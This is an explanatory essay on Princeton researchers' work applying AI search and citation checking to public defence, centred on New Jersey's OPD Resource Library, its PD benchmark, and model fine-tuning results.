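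The agent had the most trouble with wrong page numbers, catching 52.8% of them, compared with 95.2% of altered quotations, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. In the blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson therefore call for free public access to official versions of court opinions. They also want courts to explain the risk in their guides for people without lawyers, and AI companies to build citation checks into their free products. The agent also found more than ten real mistakes in the old briefs, including a citation to volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276. A lawyer could use such a checker to double-check a brief, but would still have to look up the citations it passes.

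### Stammbach's argument for search

In his 2025 interview with Princeton CITP, Stammbach said that language model output looks much the same whether it is right or wrong, so users cannot tell when to trust it. He thought it impossible to eliminate the mistakes and was more interested in how to use the technology despite them. He suggested automating tasks with a high tolerance for error and leaving critical ones alone. He gave the example of search, where he said the worst that can happen is that the program does not return a result, and the user can then search again with different words.

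Stammbach and Henderson applied this to public defence in their August 2026 article. They firmly reject automating public defence, but they argue that the dangers defenders fear, such as invented citations and breaches of lawyer-client privilege, come mostly from chatbots and other generative AI, and that rejecting all AI because of them is "too simplistic and counterproductive". They recommend that each office start by appointing an "AI officer" to work out what the office needs, write its internal policies and plan for the long term. The officer could also help negotiate with vendors.

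The case for search holds even if search is no more accurate than a chatbot. Defenders marked about a third of the results from the New Jersey search tool as irrelevant. But a lawyer can usually dismiss an irrelevant paragraph after reading a few lines, while an answer that cites an invented case looks useful until someone looks the case up.

The argument for search is weaker on confidentiality, which depends mainly on where a program runs. A lawyer who uses a search engine on an outside company's servers still sends that company the question, and a chatbot can run on the office's own computers without sending anything out. Cheong and colleagues themselves suggest that offices run open models locally. The New Jersey tool keeps its data private because it runs inside the state's own systems, where a text generator could also run.

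Stammbach accepts some uses of generated text. The New Jersey tool writes short summaries to help defenders choose which results to open. In Princeton CITP's *Facts & Fictions*, a post on preparing for oral argument, he and his co-authors hope for AI "thought partners" that criticise a lawyer's reasoning and help develop it.

In the 2025 interview, Stammbach said he perhaps did not have "such strong views" on policy recommendations, which were not at the core of his research. He hoped to have an indirect impact by finding out what public institutions need and giving other researchers datasets. He has since co-signed recommendations to defender offices, courts and AI companies, all closely tied to his lab's findings.

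### When a search misses something

A failed search is harmless only if the user notices the failure. A defender can check an invented case by looking up its citation, but search results don't show that a relevant brief is missing. A defender who sees five plausible results may conclude that the office has nothing better.

One query in the New Jersey tests was "reverse 404b". Prosecutors typically use the ordinary 404(b) rule to bring up a defendant's past acts. In the reverse version, the defence brings up somebody else's past acts to clear the client. The embedding models kept returning paragraphs about the ordinary rule. An experienced defender would notice the mistake, but repeating the query would not fix it. Some users will not recognise the mistake, because the office encourages defenders to consult old briefs when they take a case outside their specialism. Such misses are common.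 On the team's public benchmark, the best model without further training had a Recall@5 of 37%.

That number probably overstates the harm. Several briefs may make the same argument, and a defender often needs only one of them. Defenders who ask colleagues or search by keyword also miss briefs, though Stammbach and his coauthors did not measure how many. For briefs, Stammbach's argument seems reasonable as long as lawyers treat the results as a starting point and do not take an empty list as proof that no relevant brief exists.

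The case for search is much weaker for evidence. The moment that clears a client may appear only once, in one of a dozen camera recordings. Cheong and colleagues warn that if AI misses decisive evidence on the first pass, the defence may lose its chance to use it. They note that checking the citations in a motion might take two hours, but checking whether a program found every important event in 200 hours of video is a far bigger job, and watching it all would cancel the time saved. Some participants planned to watch the recordings anyway. Stammbach and Henderson list finding relevant parts of body camera footage as a promising use in their article, but do not discuss what happens when the program overlooks one. By Stammbach's own test of error tolerance, the help that 16 of 17 participants wanted is harder to justify than the tool his team built.

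### Sceptics and advocates

Some participants had objections that better software would not remove. Five said that parts of the job rest on human relationships and judgment, and one law professor said, "Clients have a right to counsel, not to machines." A retired professor worried that young lawyers would lose the ability to think creatively. Another professor said that judges and prosecutors do not always behave as published opinions suggest, so students who learn from a model based on those opinions may be unprepared for court. These objections apply less to search than to chatbots, but a new defender who copies an argument from an old brief may also learn less than one who works it out.

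Two public defenders from Washington State, D'Adre Cunningham and Sarah Hudson, also discussed AI in two episodes of mathbabe's *AI Skeptics*. One episode is titled "Garbage In, Garbage Out" and the other is about "good enough" AI governance.

The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) has published a much more forceful case for adoption than Stammbach's. In its white paper *Parity in Practice*, Clark (2026) argues that defence lawyers have an ethical obligation to use AI, and that failing to do so could amount to incompetent representation. Prosecutors are already trying out AI for managing evidence, and Clark thinks defenders must keep up. Clark asks them to review the tools they already use, then adopt written AI policies within a year, and to train their staff, whereas Stammbach and Henderson ask offices only to start planning.

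Clark is also open about the risks. One of the paper's examples is a defence lawyer who had to answer to the Illinois Supreme Court for a brief that misrepresented several cases, and who mentioned an associate's help when a judge asked about it. The argument is weakest where it moves from prosecutors' use of AI to a duty for defenders. Clark quotes research finding it "often unclear" how accurately and fairly the prosecutors' tools work, and an unreliable tool does not help a defendant just because the other side has one too. A duty to use AI would need evidence that particular tools improve representation. Defenders would also need money to meet it, which Clark acknowledges many lack. One court-appointed lawyer in the interview study could not afford even a Westlaw subscription.

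## The search tool and benchmark built with New Jersey's public defenders

### LePaRD

Before Stammbach worked on search for public defenders, he helped build a dataset for a related task. Judges often support a point by quoting an earlier decision. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, a 1980 patent case, the Supreme Court wrote that Congress must define the limits of patentability, then quoted a line from *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) about the duty of the courts. In *LePaRD*, Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2024) turned such quotations into training examples. The input is the text just before the quotation, and the correct answer is the sentence the judge quoted. A program that can predict this sentence could also suggest precedents to a lawyer partway through an argument.

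Judges' quotations from earlier decisions in effect served as the labels. The team's program searched 1.7 million published federal opinions for quotations of more than five words, kept up to 300 words before each one, and looked for the quoted words in the decisions the opinion cited. It allowed small differences, since judges sometimes change a tense or a capital letter and scanned text contains errors. Mahari and colleagues found 15.8 million quotations and matched 4.3 million of them to 1.8 million different sentences. Most of the unmatched quotations did not come from court decisions.

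Judges had quoted 64% of these sentences only once, so a model has little to learn from for most of them. Even when the researchers kept only the 10,000 most-cited sentences, the best model ranked the right one in its top ten only 59% of the time. Some phrases are also linked to their subject purely by convention. Courts use "play in the joints" for certain state actions that affect religion, though nothing in the words suggests religion. *When Machines Speak* (2026), by other researchers, uses the dataset as a test set alongside film ratings and product reviews.

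### From the announcement to the launch

Governor Murphy announced the partnership between Princeton and the public defender's office on 11 April 2024. Besides the NotebookLM pilot, the team considered a search over all state and federal case law, similar to the LePaRD task. Stammbach and colleagues decided against it because it could return decisions that a higher court had since reversed. Commercial databases track reversals, but detecting them automatically is still an open research problem.

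They instead chose the office's own appellate briefs, which defenders already consulted. In a brief, an experienced defender has selected the precedents and built them into an argument.

The office's collection covers 25 years, and old briefs can also rely on decisions that have since been overturned. To address this, the team added internal documents and public directives, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases. An alert helps only if the search returns it along with the brief, so the lawyer still has to check each precedent.

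The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender launched the tool, called the OPD Resource Library, on 8 July 2026, more than two years after the announcement. In the meantime, experienced defenders tested it in three rounds, and the New Jersey Innovation Authority and the state's Office of Information Technology helped bring it into the state's own systems.

### One question, five paragraphs

One defender asked whether the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine also applies under the Fifth Amendment. The doctrine excludes evidence that the police found only because of an earlier violation, typically an illegal search under the Fourth Amendment. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves.

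The tool searches 2,896 briefs, 168 internal documents and 351 directives. A language model split these by topic into about 140,000 paragraphs, and the tool finds the paragraphs whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The first version showed the five closest. The pipeline that Stammbach and colleagues describe also has a reranker, a model that reads the question and a paragraph together and scores how well they match. This is more accurate than comparing two separately computed embeddings, but it would be far too slow for 140,000 paragraphs, so the reranker scores only a shortlist.

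The defender sees five paragraphs by default, each with details such as the document's title and filing date. One paragraph that the researchers marked as relevant to this question comes from a public document and quotes *State v. O'Neill*, a New Jersey case that applies the doctrine to evidence from "a Fourth or Fifth Amendment violation". The quotation answers the question and gives the defender a case to cite. In the tool, the defender can open the original PDF with the relevant passage highlighted.

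The team made the generated summaries, which cover the facts and the legal issue in each result, hard to misuse:

- The summary stays hidden until the defender expands it.
- A warning in large bold type then comes first, telling the defender that the text may be incomplete or wrong.
- The page blocks copying and pasting.
- The instructions tell defenders to use summaries only to decide which documents to open.

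A lawyer in a hurry could still rely on a summary, but opening the brief and copying from it would usually be easier.

The tool runs on open-source models, and only the office's attorneys and staff can use it.

### Building a public version

The office's briefs are confidential, so the team built a public benchmark, the PD dataset. It contains 170 of the 194 queries that defenders typed during the test rounds. The researchers removed queries with personal information and those for which they found no suitable paragraph. In place of the office's own files, the dataset has 505 public appellate briefs from 2023 to 2025 and 351 directives, split into 96,032 paragraphs.

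There were too many of those paragraphs to read for every query, so the researchers collected 110 to 160 candidates per query. An embedding model called NV-Embed supplied 100 and a keyword search supplied ten. The rest were paragraphs similar to those that defenders had already marked as relevant in the office's own files. GPT-4o discarded candidates that looked irrelevant, and a reranker sorted the rest. The researchers then read up to seven paragraphs per query and decided which would help a defender. They found 543 relevant paragraphs, about three per query.

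If a relevant paragraph did not pass these filters, the benchmark counts it as irrelevant, and a model that finds it gets no credit. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much of the relevant material a defender would see.

The labels are also somewhat subjective. When an independent annotator with law school experience labelled 100 of the same pairs, agreement with the team was only fair. Cohen's kappa was 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Stammbach and colleagues attribute 66% of the disagreements to the independent annotator accepting slightly relevant paragraphs, which the team had often rejected. If so, the annotators mostly disagreed about how relevant a paragraph has to be, which is less worrying than disagreement about what the law is.

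The researchers' better argument for the benchmark is that it ranks models in much the same order as the defenders' own labels do, with a correlation of 0.79 across eight models. But the two sets of labels are not independent. They share most of their queries, and the researchers used the defenders' choices to find candidates and to train the reranker. When the researchers compared the benchmark only with the office's documents from 2023 to 2025, the correlation was 0.61 and not statistically significant. They attribute this to the small sample of 46 queries.

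### What improved the search

The benchmark's main score is Recall@5, the percentage of a query's relevant paragraphs that appear in a model's first five results, averaged over all queries. For example, a model that finds one of two relevant paragraphs for one query, none of three for another, and three of four for a third scores 50%, 0% and 75%, which average to about 42%. The best model that the team tested without further training scored 37.08%.

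| Model, without further training | Office's documents, defenders' labels | PD dataset |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 19.7 | 19.3 |
| E5-large-v2 | 29.6 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 30.9 | 29.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 51.9 | 31.3 |
| E5-mistral-7b-instruct | 42.0 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 40.2 | 37.1 |

NV-Embed's score of 51.9% on the office's documents is misleading because the first version of the tool used NV-Embed. In that round of labelling, defenders labelled only paragraphs that NV-Embed had found, so it automatically gets a perfect score on those queries.

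The team then fine-tuned four smaller models on different kinds of data. The table below shows the change in Recall@5 on the PD dataset, in percentage points.

| Training data | all-mpnet | E5-base | E5-large | Qwen3-0.6B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LePaRD | −2.0 | −17.8 | −8.0 | −8.3 | −9.0 |
| Bar exam questions | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.7 | −4.0 | −0.7 |
| Synthetic queries, simple version | +3.1 | −7.7 | −3.6 | −7.9 | −4.0 |
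| Synthetic queries, curated | +5.2 | −0.8 | +3.7 | +2.6 | +2.7 |
| Curated queries with expansion | +7.2 | +2.6 | +8.9 | +6.0 | +6.2 |

Training on LePaRD made all four models worse at finding what defenders need, although Stammbach and his co-authors had built the dataset partly to widen access to justice. The models probably got worse because LePaRD's inputs are passages of judicial prose, often full of citations, while the defenders' queries average nine words.

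Stammbach and colleagues draw the same conclusion about bar exam questions, but the evidence there is much weaker. Three of the four models improved slightly, and the negative average comes entirely from Qwen3. The same is true on the defenders' own labels.

For the simple synthetic data, the researchers had Llama 3 70B write a query for each paragraph. Many were unlike anything a defender would type, such as a question about how developmental differences affect the evaluation of children. For the curated version, they first fine-tuned Llama on the defenders' real queries, and it then wrote queries like "waiver of rights by defendant with limited English proficiency". They then discarded pairs that the reranker scored poorly and paragraphs that contained only facts, procedure or a table of contents.

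Query expansion adds legal reasoning to the query. Law students learn to analyse a problem by stating the issue, the rule, its application and the conclusion. Llama writes such an analysis for each query, then a longer version of the query, and the tool searches with all of this text. With curated training data and expansion, E5-large reached 36.26%, close to the best untrained model, which is many times larger. This saves less computing power than the difference in size suggests, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama has to process every query first.

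These gains may not fully carry over to another office. The model that wrote the curated queries had learned from the same defenders' queries that make up the test. On the defenders' own labels, Qwen3's score fell by about four points with either method.

The reranker results are more convincing because the researchers tested on queries they had held back from training. Since defenders marked about two thirds of the labelled results as relevant, a program that accepts everything gets an F1 score of 80.3%. Most off-the-shelf rerankers did worse. After fine-tuning on the defenders' labels, the best one reached 88.4%. Of the paragraphs it accepted, 87% were relevant, and it rejected about a tenth of the relevant ones.

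### Queries that fail

The team also sorted the queries by what the defender wanted. Most often this was a legal standard, rule or doctrine, such as the standard for ordering a passenger out of a car. Other defenders wanted a definition, briefs on a topic or arguments for a position, and some wanted to know whether a case was still good law.

Keyword queries, such as the rule number "803(c)(27)", had the highest rate of unhelpful results, 38%. Defenders are used to typing such queries into commercial databases, which look for the exact characters. An embedding represents general meaning, and a rule number has hardly any meaning beyond its characters, so a paragraph about a neighbouring rule can seem almost as close a match as one about the right rule.

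The search for "reverse 404b" probably returned only the ordinary rule because the two rules share nearly all their vocabulary. A model can easily lose the difference between them when it reduces a whole paragraph to one embedding. Query expansion might help by spelling out that the defence wants to blame someone else.

Some queries need several steps. One defender asked whether any published New Jersey opinion had addressed *Counterman v. Colorado*. To answer this, a program would have to find every state opinion that cites the case, check which ones are published, and read those to see whether they deal with the case's main arguments. Stammbach and colleagues suggest that AI agents could do this in future, but they would need a database of court opinions, which the Resource Library does not have.

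### A model trained on court opinions

The lab has separately trained a model on such opinions. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026), a paper with Henderson, Stammbach started from ModernBERT, a newer relative of the RoBERTa models he had used for fact-checking. He continued its training on 8.3 million American court opinions by hiding 30% of the text and having the model fill in the gaps. Each run took at most about three days on a single graphics processor. The model can process around 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, more than the average court opinion contains, whereas the original BERT could process only 512.

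It was not obvious that this would help, because ModernBERT had already been trained on about 500 times as much text as the original BERT. Most gains were between one and three points. The smaller version, for example, improved from 65.3% to 67.5% at sorting Supreme Court opinions into 14 subject areas. The models became worse at filling in terms from the European Court of Human Rights, which is unsurprising after training on so much American text.

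For defender search, the team fine-tuned both the ordinary ModernBERT and the legal version on the curated synthetic queries. The legal version reached a Recall@5 of 23.4% on the PD dataset, compared with 18.7% for the ordinary one. On the defenders' own labels, the difference was only half a point, within the margin of error. E5-large, trained on the same queries, scored 31.1%. Legal pre-training therefore helped ModernBERT somewhat, but an office that wants a search tool would do better to start with a model already trained for search.

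### CourtListener

Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, introduced search by meaning for software developers in November 2025 and for all users of its website in May 2026. Gao thanks Stammbach and Henderson as two of several volunteers in *Semantic Search API Now Live!* (2025), and thanks them again for their "contributions and wisdom" in *Semantic Search Is Now on CourtListener* (2026). Gao doesn't specify what they contributed in either post.

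They did not contribute the search model. According to Free Law Project's *Semantic Search* (2025), the service uses an embedding model from the company Nomic, which Free Law Project fine-tuned on 2,828 excerpts from opinions, with queries written by GPT-4o. This training data resembles the simple synthetic data that mostly lowered recall for New Jersey's defenders. Free Law Project acknowledges that real queries may differ from synthetic ones and plans to collect real ones for testing. To address the keyword problem, CourtListener lets users put a term in quotation marks, then runs a keyword search alongside the embedding search and merges the results.

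Free Law Project does use the Princeton model for another task. Its *Case-law block tagger*, a fine-tuned version of the large legal ModernBERT, marks the parts of a scanned opinion, such as the parties, court, judges and date, so that a computer can file the opinion correctly. The tagger reached an F1 score of 93.7% on volumes not used in training. Free Law Project does not compare it with a tagger built on ordinary ModernBERT, so the effect of Princeton's extra training is unknown.

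### Effects on defenders' work

The main claim about the Resource Library's benefits comes from Jennifer Sellitti, who heads the public defender's office. Stammbach and Henderson quote her speech at a 2025 OECD meeting on access to justice: "What once took hours – gathering the core legal arguments – now takes seconds." She spoke before the official launch, so she can only have been describing the tool during testing. Her comparison also leaves out the time lawyers spend reading the results and checking the precedents, which she said they still do.

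Later accounts add little evidence. ABA Journal's *New Jersey introduces 'first-of-its-kind' AI tool for public defenders* relies on the office's press release and on Sellitti's comments to the legal news service Law360. In their August 2026 article, Stammbach and Henderson again cite her for the claim that defenders now have more time with clients. Neither article gives usage figures or compares how long research takes with and without the tool.

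The researchers measured relevance and found that about two thirds of the results were relevant, which makes it plausible that the tool saves time over asking colleagues. But a relevant paragraph can come from a brief that lost. Stammbach and colleagues hope that defenders will reuse "winning strategies", but the labels record only relevance, so weak arguments could spread through the office as easily as strong ones.

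All this evidence comes from one office in one state. Stammbach and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may favour New Jersey law and the habits of the people who labelled it, and they advise others to check whether the results hold elsewhere. They have released the dataset, models and code so that other offices can run this check. Those offices could also measure the time saved by giving defenders similar research questions with and without the tool and having experienced colleagues grade the arguments they find.
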